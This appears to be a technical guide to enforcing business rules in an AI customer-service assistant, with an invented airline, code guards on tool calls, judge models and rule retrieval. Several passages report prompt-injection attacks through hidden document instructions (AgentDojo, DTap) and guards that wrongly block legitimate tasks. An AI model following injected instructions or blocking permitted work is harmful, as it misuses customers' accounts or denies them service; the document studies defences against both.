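Developers can also train a model to respect priorities. *SoFA* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, ranked a fixed set of general principles at least as high as the rule given for the conversation, and that rule above the user's request. The researchers generated about 20,000 rules and 42,000 requests of three types: those to which a rule applied, those to which it didn't, and those that urged the model to break it. The trained model still read its rule in the prompt. Training taught it to rank rules above requests,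 but not how to rank 200 business rules against one another, so the airline would still have to write that ranking down. The three types of request would make good sample cases for each entry in the list.

### Three more questions for each rule

The first way to sort rules is by whether a program can check them. A program can find an exclamation mark using only the reply, but to check a refund it also needs the payment and flight records. Deciding whether a sentence acknowledges the customer's trouble takes judgement, and judges differ. The three models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges agreed with each other in only 68% to 77% of cases, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the rules, so when judges disagree about a rule, it may be better to clarify its wording before looking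 for a better judge.

The next factor is how much harm one violation does. The worst case can be far from the typical one, and harm the airline can't undo matters more. The airline can easily refund an overcharge for a bag, but it may be unable to recover an excessive refund. If it made 50 wrong refund decisions a day at an average loss of €100, it would lose €5,000 a day, many times what it pays to send the rules in the prompt.

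The final question is how often the rule will change. OpenAI's revisions to its Model Spec give some idea of what tends to last. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version drops most style rules. The red lines stayed the same. Mowshowitz also noticed that the rule about controlling side effects had moved from root to user level. A rule's priority can therefore change independently of its wording, so the list should record them separately.

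Some rules exist only to make up for a weakness in the model. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer ones learned to do this in training. The airline should mark these rules and test whether it still needs them each time it changes models. It should also record prices and limits separately from the logic that uses them, because the €300 will probably change long before the exception for cancelled flights does.

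### The three airline rules, sorted

The entries on future changes are assumptions about this invented airline.

| | Refund limit | Tone | Baggage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | Complex conditional, depth 2 | Behavioural, four entries | Complex conditional, depth 4 |
| Can a program check it? | Yes, with payment, approval and flight records | Exclamation marks only | Yes, with the booking, customer status and bag weight |
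| Harm from one violation | Possibly hundreds of euros, hard to recover | An irritated customer | At most €60 per bag, easy to refund |
| Likely changes | The limit, about once a year | Rare | Prices, several times a year |
| Priority | Above tone and goodwill | Below the refund limit | Not stated |
| Still to settle | €300 per request, booking or customer? | Does the ban on jokes cover every conversation? | Price of a third bag, and trips with mixed legs |

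The refund and baggage rules are of the same kind, and a program can check both. A refund error costs more, but the baggage rule has more steps to get wrong and will need more frequent updates. Both rules can apply in the same conversation. If the assistant overcharges for a bag and the customer asks for the money back, the refund limit applies too.

The tone rule shows why it helps to split rules into parts before sorting them. As a single entry, it would be classed as impossible for a program to check, even though a program can check one of its four parts perfectly.

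## Checking rules in code or with a second model

The refund limit is a good first rule to put in a guard because mistakes cost money and a program can catch them. The assistant issues refunds and changes bookings through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A guard can check each tool call before it takes effect, or the text of each reply before the customer receives it.

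A guard needs the proposed call and the facts the rule depends on, and the source of those facts matters. The guard in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) accepts facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages, so an assistant's statement that a manager has approved a refund doesn't affect the decision.

### The refund limit as a program

```
check_refund(booking_id, amount):
    booking = booking_system.find(booking_id)
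    if booking or flight status is missing:
        return BLOCK("Status unknown. Pass to a human agent.")

    refunded = payments.total_refunded(booking_id)

    if booking.cancelled_by == "airline":
        due = booking.fare_paid - refunded
        if amount == due: return ALLOW
        return BLOCK("Airline cancelled. Amount due: " + due)

    if approvals.cover(booking_id, amount): return ALLOW
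    if refunded + amount <= 300: return ALLOW
    return BLOCK("Over €300. Pass to a human agent.")
```

The code checks the exception for cancelled flights before the limit, so the limit never applies to them. The code also has to define what the €300 maximum covers. This version adds up all refunds on a booking, so a second claim for €250 goes to a human agent.

Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision, so the check adds almost no delay. But it can only stop a wrong payment. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer with a cancelled flight that no refund is due, it never requests a payment, and the guard has nothing to check. The assistant could also promise a customer €500 and the guard would then block the payment. The airline should therefore also keep the refund limit in the prompt, or in whatever replaces it.

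### What to do after a violation

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) compared five responses on a test in which attackers try to make an assistant misuse its tools. The assistant ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action and continue with the plan | 0% | 38.1% |
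| Stop only the offending tool call and return nothing | 0% | 44.6% |
| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan, without blocking | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Stop the call, name the rule and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63.3% |

Explaining the refusal had a smaller effect when Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks in *LEANGUARD* (2026). When the guard returned the failed rule and a hint instead of a bare denial, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Task completion rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The explanation adds almost no overhead, so the airline should include it anyway.

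If a booking change needs the customer's explicit consent, the guard can hold the change until the customer agrees. In Yu and colleagues' system, each "yes" covers one attempt, so the assistant must ask again if that attempt fails.

A guard that checks text can also have the reply rewritten. *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop in which one model judges the reply, a second is shown the policies the reply broke and rewrites it, and the first judges the result. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the customer gets a refusal. A refusal is sensible for dangerous content, but if the reply only breaks the airline's tone rule, sending it anyway would be better.

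### Turning a written policy into checks

Writing checks for a large rule set by hand is slow. Yu and colleagues automate most of the work with a four-step compiler.

1. A program splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one came from.
2. A language model turns each clause into candidate rules. It has to pick a condition from a fixed list of predicates, which are yes-or-no tests such as "the cabin is basic economy", and name the tools the rule covers. People write the predicates and their code in advance, 34 of them for three kinds of business. The model repeats this step five times.
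3. A program compares each candidate with the available tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work. It also drops candidates that appeared in only a minority of the five runs.
4. A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

Each finished rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while its predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks the call until its predicate is true. If a fact the predicate depends on is missing, a precondition blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through. Preconditions are therefore safer for rules about consent or approval.

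The third step was essential. The model turned a retailer's instruction to authenticate customers at the start into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past it. In the airline policy, a rule about consent covered eight tools that only look things up, so customers would have had to approve a flight-status check. The program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail ones for faults of this kind. After it merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate trial with all these checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

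A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required the assistant to make sure a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an unguarded assistant. The ban would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. The airline can run the same test on its own records before putting a guard into use.

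### Fewer violations, and some wrong refusals

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, running 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. The assistant used Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, and had the policy in its prompt whether or not the guard was on. They scored every call that changed data using a separate, hand-written rule set.

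| | Airline, prompt only | Airline, with guard | Retail, prompt only | Retail, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-changing calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Many of the violations were changes made without the customer's consent, and the scoring required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the prompt-only violation rates drop to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in the last row almost disappears. The guarded airline assistant made 116 changes instead of 353, but it completed at least as many tasks because most of the missing changes were violations. A stronger model would break fewer rules when given them only in the prompt, so the guard would have less to correct.

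The same airline rules worked with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, without recompiling. Violations fell from 86.9% of data-changing calls to 7.1%.

How much legitimate work a guard blocks depends on the rule. Yu and colleagues also wrote short security policies for AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in documents can take over an assistant. In banking, the guard reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In Slack, a workplace messaging service, successful attacks fell from 70.5% to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The Slack rules allowed the assistant to write only to people and channels the user had named, but many ordinary Slack tasks involve people and channels the assistant finds by reading messages. Airline refunds are closer to the banking case, because the customer usually identifies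 the booking.

### Proving the checks correct

Sankar and colleagues write the policy in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their policies contain permits, requirements and prohibitions. For a proposed call in context $c$, with applicable permits $\mathcal{P}$, requirements $\mathcal{R}$ and prohibitions $\mathcal{F}$, the guard decides by

$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\wedge \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \neg f(c) \;\wedge\; \text{no errors}.$$

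A call can go ahead only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds and no prohibition holds. Missing data counts as an error, so it blocks the call. Prohibitions always override permits, which would settle the conflict over part-used business-class trips in favour of the prohibition.

Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring the assistant to look up a booking before changing it. The researchers proved in advance that the guard's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history, so the guard needs no new proofs during a conversation. A model drafted the 45 rules for τ²-bench, and people corrected them.

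Without the guard, the five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With the guard, they made none. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard denied calls without explanation, a statistically significant drop. It fell to 70.9% when the guard explained its denials, a drop that could be due to chance. On DTap, a test of resistance to attacks, the guard reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had given the assistant no permission to change anything, so tasks that required a change failed. In telecom, where few tasks required one, completion stayed at about 75%.

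Miculicich and colleagues have a model write the policy as a Python function, along with conditions that must hold before and after the function runs. A verification program then tries to prove that the function meets those conditions. If it does not, the program returns a counterexample, which the model uses to fix the function. Each time the function runs, a language model extracts its inputs, such as the refund amount, from the conversation. The proof does not cover this step, so it doesn't protect against errors caused by the model misreading the amount. On a test of restricted web actions, the version using GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but the policy permitted about 9% of the actions it blocked.

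### Rules that need a judge

Apart from its ban on exclamation marks, the airline's tone rule would have to start like this:

```
if reports_trouble(message) and not already_acknowledged(conversation):
    require acknowledges_trouble(first_sentence(reply))
```

The functions need a model because they are hard to write in ordinary code. A search for "delay" or "lost" would miss "my suitcase never turned up" and wrongly match "is there a delay on tonight's flight?" Recognising an acknowledgement or a joke is harder still.

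One option is a judge model that reads the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a developer's policy and a piece of text, reason about them and return a label. The airline could change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. But sending the judge all 200 rules with every reply would add 12,000 tokens each time, and judges also perform poorly with many rules at once. On an OpenAI test that gave the judge several policies together and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, the larger safeguard model scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

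The airline should therefore give a judge only the rules that code cannot check, preferably a few at a time. *Jev-Guard* (2026) first selects the relevant policy from an editable tree and then judges the action. Its judgements were right in 93.7% of 7,033 cases, and the two steps together took 240 milliseconds on average.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with an assistant that had the policy in its own prompt, using 1,070 cases, half of them requests designed to produce a violation.

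| Who applied the policy | Violations that got through | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, the assistant itself | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-6-luna as judge | 16.6% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge, untrained | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge, trained | 8.2% | 7.5% |

The last judge was trained to apply policies, but it still reads the policy text for each decision. The test used rules that code could enforce, such as spending limits and forbidden hours, so we can learn little from it about how well the judge assesses tone.

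Wrongly blocked replies matter more when violations are rare. If 1% of the airline's 100,000 daily replies break the tone rule, a judge with the error rates in the table's last row would stop about 920 bad replies and 7,400 good ones. That may be acceptable if flagged replies only go back for rewriting, but not if they go to a human agent.

The other option is a classifier, a model trained to recognise violations of one policy. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) receives no policy text when it runs, while most of the models it is compared with need its 14-category policy in their prompts. Leaving out the policy saves context, but the airline would have to retrain the classifier whenever a rule's meaning changed. A high score on the original policy also doesn't predict how well a classifier will adapt to a new one. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers trained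 and tested earlier Llama Guard safety classifiers on the same fixed categories.

Classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard on some complex risks, as OpenAI itself acknowledges, according to TechInformed. The airline's tone rule suits a classifier because the rule rarely changes and past replies can serve as training examples. Some classifiers read the main model's activations instead of its text (see "Steering the model when a condition is detected").

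Bei and colleagues try to make learned policies easier to change by storing each one as a separate entry. They represent a reply and its request as a vector $z$ of length 1, and policy $p$ as a small set of directions $U_p$. The score

$$e_p = \lVert U_p^{\top} z \rVert^2$$

measures how much of the vector lies along those directions. Adding a policy leaves the other policies' scores unchanged, although the final verdict can still shift because it depends on all the scores together.

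### Enforcing format while the model writes

Constrained decoding prevents a format error instead of detecting it afterwards. Before the model chooses each token, the software works out the set $A$ of tokens that the format allows next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A .$$

The airline could remove every token that contains an exclamation mark, or require a baggage quote to have a route, a bag number and a price in euros. The quote would always have a price, but the price could be wrong. The technique is also useful for guards. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) lists support for Structured Outputs, which makes replies follow a fixed layout so that other software can read the guard's verdict reliably.

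### What a guard can enforce in principle

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that guards that decide before each action and never interfere with compliant behaviour can enforce only safety properties. These are rules for which every violation becomes certain at some definite point. Such a guard can enforce a spending cap by refusing any payment that would exceed it, but it can't enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, because a missing confirmation might still arrive. The guard can't recall a payment it has allowed, and refusing the payment would interfere with conversations in which the confirmation would have followed.

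Rewording a rule can help a guard enforce it. For example, a guard can enforce "after a refund, take no other action until the confirmation has gone out", although the assistant might still do nothing and never send the confirmation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks rules about the order of tool calls in this way. On 152 labelled runs, the system caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It can block a call that comes too early, but if a rule requires a later action, it checks whether that action happened only when the run ends.

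For rules that need a judge, Ray shows that every judge has a minimum rate of wrong blocks for each rate of missed violations, and that software using only the same information can't lower that minimum. In a live test of 949 runs per setting, a strict judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and had no clear effect on attacks.

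### Correct checks of the wrong rule

The main objection to compiled checks is that they enforce the translated rule even when it differs from the policy. In Yu and colleagues' test, for example, the airline policy prohibits modifying basic economy flights but allows customers to change cabin on them. The same tool makes both changes, and the compiled rule blocks that tool for every basic economy booking, so it refuses legitimate upgrades. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so all 228 refusals by the compiled checks looked correct when measured against them. The researchers found the error only when they compared individual refusals with the full policy.

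Proofs don't guarantee that the rules were translated correctly. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot catch errors or omissions in the translation, and Miculicich and colleagues rely on the user to confirm that the generated conditions match what was meant. Omissions are especially easy to miss because a clause without a rule causes no error message, and the guard never enforces it. In Yu and colleagues' test, the compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

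A prompted model also misreads rules, but usually not in the same way every time, whereas a wrong check in code fails on every matching request. This consistency can do more damage, but it makes the fault easier to find and fix permanently. For the refund limit, someone who has not seen the code should write test cases from the original rule, including refunds of €300 and €301 and flights cancelled by the airline and by the customer. The airline can then run the check for a few weeks, only recording what it would have blocked, and have staff read those cases before letting it stop payments.

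## Loading only the rules that apply

A guard can stop a wrong refund, but the assistant still needs the refund limit to give the customer a correct answer. The airline can keep all 200 rules in a store and have its software copy a few into the prompt at each turn. Loading 25 rules takes 1,500 tokens, compared with 12,000 for all 200. The model still reads the loaded rules as text, unlike the learned rules that Liu and colleagues call up with a policy identifier (see "Fine-tuning on worked cases").

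The saving can disappear in a long conversation. If the software adds 25 rules at each turn and keeps the old ones, the rules take up 15,000 tokens after ten turns, more than the full set. The software should replace the previous turn's rules and put the new ones after the conversation so that the provider can still cache the history.

### What a missed rule costs

The formula for fully compliant replies ("Measuring how well the prompt works") also applies to searches. If the search finds each of 12 applicable rules with probability $s = 0.97$, and misses are independent, it finds all 12 only $0.97^{12}$, or 69%, of the time. In the other 31% of replies, the assistant lacks at least one rule it needs.

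The model also has to follow the rules it receives. Write $r_{\text{short}}$ for how reliably it follows a rule in the short prompt and $r_{\text{long}}$ for the same figure with all 200 rules. If every missed rule leads to a violation, loading a selection improves compliance only when

$$s \cdot r_{\text{short}} > r_{\text{long}} .$$

If the model follows 99% of rules in the short prompt and 97% in the long one, the search must find more than about 98% of the applicable rules for the short prompt to do better. Some missed rules do no harm. An assistant without the tone rule may still avoid jokes, but it is unlikely to guess that a second bag costs €60.

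A model can complete more tasks when it gets only the relevant rules than when its prompt contains all of them. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants for an invented bank with 698 policy and product documents, totaling about 195,000 tokens. The average task required 18.6 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 12% of tasks with every document in its prompt, 23% to 26% when it searched for documents, and 33% when the researchers gave it the ones each task required. The bank's documents are 16 times as long in total as the airline's rules, so the airline should expect a smaller gain. The airline's baseline test with hand-picked rules shows the most it could gain from selecting rules.

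### Why rules are harder to find than facts

A question about a fact usually shares words with its answer. "How long does a refund take?" resembles "Refunds take five to seven business days." A rule may share few words with the messages it applies to, because its condition describes a kind of situation that customers can express in many ways. The tone rule applies to "I've been at gate 14 since noon and nobody tells us anything", although the message doesn't mention a delay. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) identify this weak match in wording as one of two main difficulties in their test, which draws on 4.94 million abstract rules. The other is that the rules a model needs change from one step of its reasoning to the next.

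Some rules depend on earlier turns. If a customer who has been discussing bags writes "And the second one?", the baggage rule applies, but nothing in the message would match it in a search. Searching with the last few messages helps, though it also retrieves rules for matters already settled. Other rules depend on another request from the same customer. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer wants to dispute a charge and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects a higher limit while a dispute is pending. Many assistants handled the requests in the order the customer mentioned them.

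A rule may also be an exception to another rule, or override it. Suppose a gold member demands €500 and the search returns the rule about settling gold members' complaints generously, but not the refund limit. The assistant will then do worse than if it had neither rule. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) tested searches over traffic rules for automated driving. One search found 66% of the rules that identified a risk, but its recall for the full chains of rules behind those conclusions was only 51%. The airline can reduce this problem by using the priorities in its rule list, so that whenever the software loads a rule, it also loads the rules that override it.

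### Searching by similarity or routing to a section

In a similarity search, an embedding model turns the request and each rule into vectors $q$ and $v_i$. The software loads the rules with the highest scores on

$$\cos(q, v_i) = \frac{q \cdot v_i}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert},$$

which is largest when the two vectors point in the same direction. General-purpose embeddings often miss fine differences between rules. *RIMRULE* (2026) therefore describes requests and rules using the same set of fields, discards tool rules that don't fit the available tools, and ranks the rest by similarity. The airline's fields could include the task, route and customer status.

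The other approach is to route each request to a section of the rule set. For example, if a classifier decides that a message concerns refunds, the software loads all 30 refund rules, or 1,800 tokens. Exceptions within the section load with the rules they limit. But if the classifier picks the wrong section, the assistant gets none of the rules for that task. Some conversations also need two sections, such as one about refunding a baggage fee.

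*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs on a simulated airline with more than 10,000 internal documents and a limit of 12,000 tokens per model call. Routing to prompt sections tied for first with a searchable graph of rules and a set of linked notes that the assistant explored with file commands. Similarity and keyword search over the original documents came last, 13 percentage points behind. Nearly half of that design's failed checks involved a rule it had not retrieved.

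All three leading designs used rules that a model had already extracted from the documents, so cleaner text explains part of their lead. The assistant also scored 9 to 10 points higher with file commands than with the search index when searching the same notes or documents. File commands let it see headings and notice that a page was only a draft, while the index returned isolated passages.

Routing also works better with caching than choosing rules individually does. At the price and traffic assumed earlier, sending 25 individually chosen rules costs $150 a day because the combination changes too often for caching to help. Sending the full cached set costs $120 a day, and sending a fixed section of 30 rules at the start of the prompt costs $18 if every request hits the cache.

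### PolicyBank: rules on request

The software can give the model a tool for requesting rules instead of searching for them before each reply. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) organises the policy by what each tool can do. Cancelling a booking, for example, has separate entries for insured trips and for trips that don't qualify. Each entry states what triggers it, what the model must verify, who is eligible and what to do. When the model calls the rule-request tool, it sees the entries' headings, picks the relevant ones and receives their full text. The model is instructed to do this before handling any new request, or when the customer's aim changes.

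After each test conversation, a second model reads the transcript and a developer's comments, then adds or corrects PolicyBank entries. These revisions are meant to repair policies that don't express what the company intended. For example, one airline's policy offered compensation only to delayed passengers who wanted to change or cancel their bookings, but the airline also meant to compensate eligible passengers who kept theirs. The table compares PolicyBank with an assistant that had the full original policy in its prompt.

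| Model and business | Ordinary tasks: full prompt | Ordinary tasks: PolicyBank | Tasks with a policy gap: full prompt | Tasks with a policy gap: PolicyBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66% | 70% | 1% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62% | 69% | 30% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, retail | 82% | 85% | 31% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, retail | 87% | 89% | 47% | 78% |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting the rules, which would also help a long prompt. Each gap task came right after a related one on which the system had received feedback. When developers told Gemini only whether it had passed, not what it should have done, it succeeded on 31% of the airline's gap tasks instead of 74%.

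The more relevant result for the airline is that an assistant that had to request PolicyBank entries performed only slightly worse than one that had every entry in its prompt. Choi and colleagues warn that weaker models may use the tool less effectively.

### Skill files

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes three levels of loading. The model always sees each skill's name and a short description, opens the main instructions when the skill seems relevant, and reads other files only if those instructions refer to them. An airline's baggage skill could keep its rules in the main file and its price tables in another.

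*Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) found that loading only the relevant skills in full used up to 81.7% fewer tokens than loading all of them. The extra step increased the average response time from 1.75 to 2.01 seconds with 50 skills and the small Qwen3-8B model.

The descriptions also take up context. If each of the airline's rules were a separate skill with a 15-token description, the catalogue would use 3,000 tokens, twice as much as 25 complete rules. Such a long catalogue would also be harder to use. In *SkillBrowser* (2026), models opened the required skill less often as more descriptions were added, even though the tasks stayed the same. About 15 skills, one for each type of customer request, would suit the airline better than 200.

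### PolicyGuide: tracking the next step

Some policies prescribe an order of steps, so the software can choose rules by the step the conversation has reached. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) represents a procedure as a graph and shows the assistant one step at a time. After each tool call, ordinary code reads the result and selects the next step. GPT-4o, an old model, scored 0.717 this way and 0.564 with the whole procedure in its prompt, on a measure that gives credit only when every tool call is in the right order. The gain came from conversations where a customer left out information or a tool failed, and the two designs scored almost the same when nothing went wrong.

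Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, use a second model, the verifier, to track progress. They first have a model compile the policy into a graph, then check it by hand. Before each reply to the customer, the verifier goes through these steps:

1. It updates the list of the customer's open requests.
2. For each request, it starts from the last recorded position in the graph and checks whether the conversation and tool results satisfy each step.
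3. It stops at the first step they don't satisfy and tells the assistant what to do next.
4. The software saves the new position for the next turn.

The system can also intercept an action whose required steps are incomplete ("Checking rules in code or with a second model").

The researchers ran each τ²-bench task four times with GPT-5.4 and measured the share of tasks it completed all four times. PolicyGuide raised that share from 46.0% to 62.0% for airline tasks and from 19.3% to 61.4% for telecom tasks, compared with an assistant working from the policy alone. The retail increase, from 59.6% to 61.4%, could be due to chance. Telecom benefits most because 54% of its requirements depend on the order of steps, compared with 5% for airline and 4% for retail.

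Most of the improvement depended on using the graph and the verifier together. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the unguided assistant completed 25.0% in all four runs. Putting the graph in its prompt raised this to 32.5%, and a verifier with the written policy but no graph reached 35.0%. Using the graph and the verifier together raised it to 67.5%.

PolicyGuide's verifier reads the whole policy and the graph at every call, which takes about 23,000 to 32,000 tokens. Conversations also take about 5.5 times as long. In the airline tests, PolicyGuide cost $0.40 per conversation. If our airline's 100,000 daily replies came from 10,000 conversations, that would be $4,000 a day. PolicyGuide may still be worth using for long procedures, but it doesn't keep rule text from filling the context window.

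### How many rules to load

Loading more rules than a reply needs, called over-fetching, makes the search less likely to miss one that applies. If loading 50 rules instead of 25 raised the chance of finding each applicable rule from 97% to 99%, the search would find all 12 in 89% of cases, using 3,000 tokens. But each extra rule is less likely to be relevant, and the assistant may act on one that doesn't apply. When *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* increased one search from 5 results to 16, recall rose from 18% to 66%, while the share of retrieved rules that applied fell from 11% to 8%. With another search, recall rose only from 29% to 34%, and that share fell from 13% to 4%. The airline should choose the number of rules that gives the most fully compliant replies, not the highest recall, because loading all 200 would always maximize recall.

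It is safer to always load the rules where a miss would do serious harm. The airline could load its ten most critical rules every time and use the search to find 15 more, which still takes 1,500 tokens. If four of the 12 applicable rules are among the ten and the search still finds each of the others 97% of the time, the chance of having all 12 rises from 69% to 78%. The refund limit belongs among the ten because a mistake is expensive, and the tone rule does because it applies often and is hard to find by wording. The baggage rule can be left to the search, since customers asking about bags usually say so.

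Devanathan and colleagues saw the same arrangement in some of the best assistants for a software company. These assistants kept the core rules in a fixed, cached prompt and searched only for unusual procedures, so 50% to 70% of support tickets needed no search.

### Finding the failures in the logs

A missing rule causes no error message, and the reply may look reasonable. For every reply, the airline should log the search query, the version and score of each rule it loaded, and any rules the model requested. Staff can then mark the rules that apply in a sample of conversations and compare them with the rules that were loaded.

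| Failure | What the log shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and the request share no words | The rule scored below the cut-off | Store sample customer messages with the rule |
| The rule depends on an earlier turn | The query is "yes" or "the second one", and the rule was in an earlier prompt | Search with recent messages and keep rules until the request is closed |
| An exception or overriding rule is missing | Only one of two linked rules is in the prompt | Load linked rules together |
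| The classifier picked the wrong section | All the rules for one task are missing | Load the two likeliest sections when the classifier is unsure |
| The model didn't ask for rules | The customer raised a new request, but no tool call followed | Have the software make the call |
| The model had the rule and broke it | The rule is in the prompt | Reword the rule or add a guard |

To confirm that a missing rule caused a mistake, staff can add it by hand and run the reply again. Often the search isn't the cause. In Devanathan and colleagues' simulated airline, four in ten tickets failed even when the assistant's store contained every rule they required. If the model writes its own search queries, the airline should also repeat these checks when it changes models. In Shi and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents it needed, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning found 28% with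 the same search index.

Requests that match no rule should be logged separately. *Designer-RSI* (2026), which describes a graphic design assistant, records them as uncovered. A similarity search always returns its nearest results, so the airline needs a minimum score to detect these requests. In some cases the search will have missed a relevant rule, and in others no such rule will exist. Devanathan and colleagues deleted the rule stating which team handled a certain type of request. The assistants built by six of the seven models they tested then got every such ticket wrong, sending customers to a team named only in a retired note. When no rule scores high enough, the airline's assistant should pass the customer to a human agent.

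## Replacing the rule text with learned tokens, caches or generated adapters

A search can miss a rule, and the rules it finds still fill part of the prompt. The airline could avoid both problems by converting all 200 rules once into a small set of numbers that it attaches to the model for every reply. These numbers can form a learned token, a learned cache, or an adapter generated by another network. The model's weights don't change, so removing the added numbers restores the original model.

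Some published results come close to those obtained with the full text, but most of the tests involve personas, arithmetic or questions about a document. Rules are harder than facts here, as they are in a search, because a message may not mention the condition that makes a rule apply. The customer stuck at gate 14 doesn't mention a delay, so the model has to infer that the tone rule applies.

### One token in place of a prompt

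The idea goes back to gist tokens, introduced in 2023. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes them as special tokens that compress a task instruction. Training teaches the model to respond to the gist tokens as it would to the full instruction. According to *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026), later methods handled longer texts, but most compressed them only about fourfold because quality dropped sharply beyond that.

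Dong and colleagues replace a whole system prompt with a single vector, called a Behavior-Equivalent Token. The three-part training requires the prompt, an open-weight model and 100 to 180 sample user messages, but no human-written example answers.

1. Once for each model, they train a helper token that means "repeat the text above". After any text, it makes the model reproduce that text.
2. For a particular prompt, they train a new token so that the new token followed by the helper makes the model reproduce the prompt.
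3. In the same training run, the model answers sample messages with the full prompt in view. The new token is then adjusted until the model, seeing only the token, gives nearly the same probabilities for each next word of those answers ("Training the model to behave as if it had the prompt").

Write $b$ for the new token, $a$ for the helper and $s_1, \dots, s_m$ for the tokens of the prompt. The reconstruction loss is

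$$L_{\text{recon}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(s_j \mid b, a, s_1, \dots, s_{j-1}),$$

which is small when the model recites the prompt accurately. The total loss adds the imitation loss from the last part:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{imitate}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9 .$$

Imitation therefore gets nine times the weight of reconstruction. Results were consistently good once $\lambda$ reached about 0.5, and poor when reconstruction dominated.

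A token can make a model recite the prompt perfectly and still be useless as a replacement for it. A prompt normally makes the model act on the text rather than recite it, so a token that triggers recitation has a different effect. Many unrelated vectors can also trigger the same recitation, so success at reciting is weak evidence of how a vector affects other requests. When Dong and colleagues trained a token only to reproduce the text, three Llama models solved less than 3% of the problems in an arithmetic test, compared with 42% to 74% with no prompt at all.

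The helper token fixes this by encoding the instruction to recite, so the new token only has to encode the content. Adding reconstruction to imitation then works better than imitation alone, and raised Qwen3-4B's score on a test of personas from 72% to 93%.

### What "98% of performance" means

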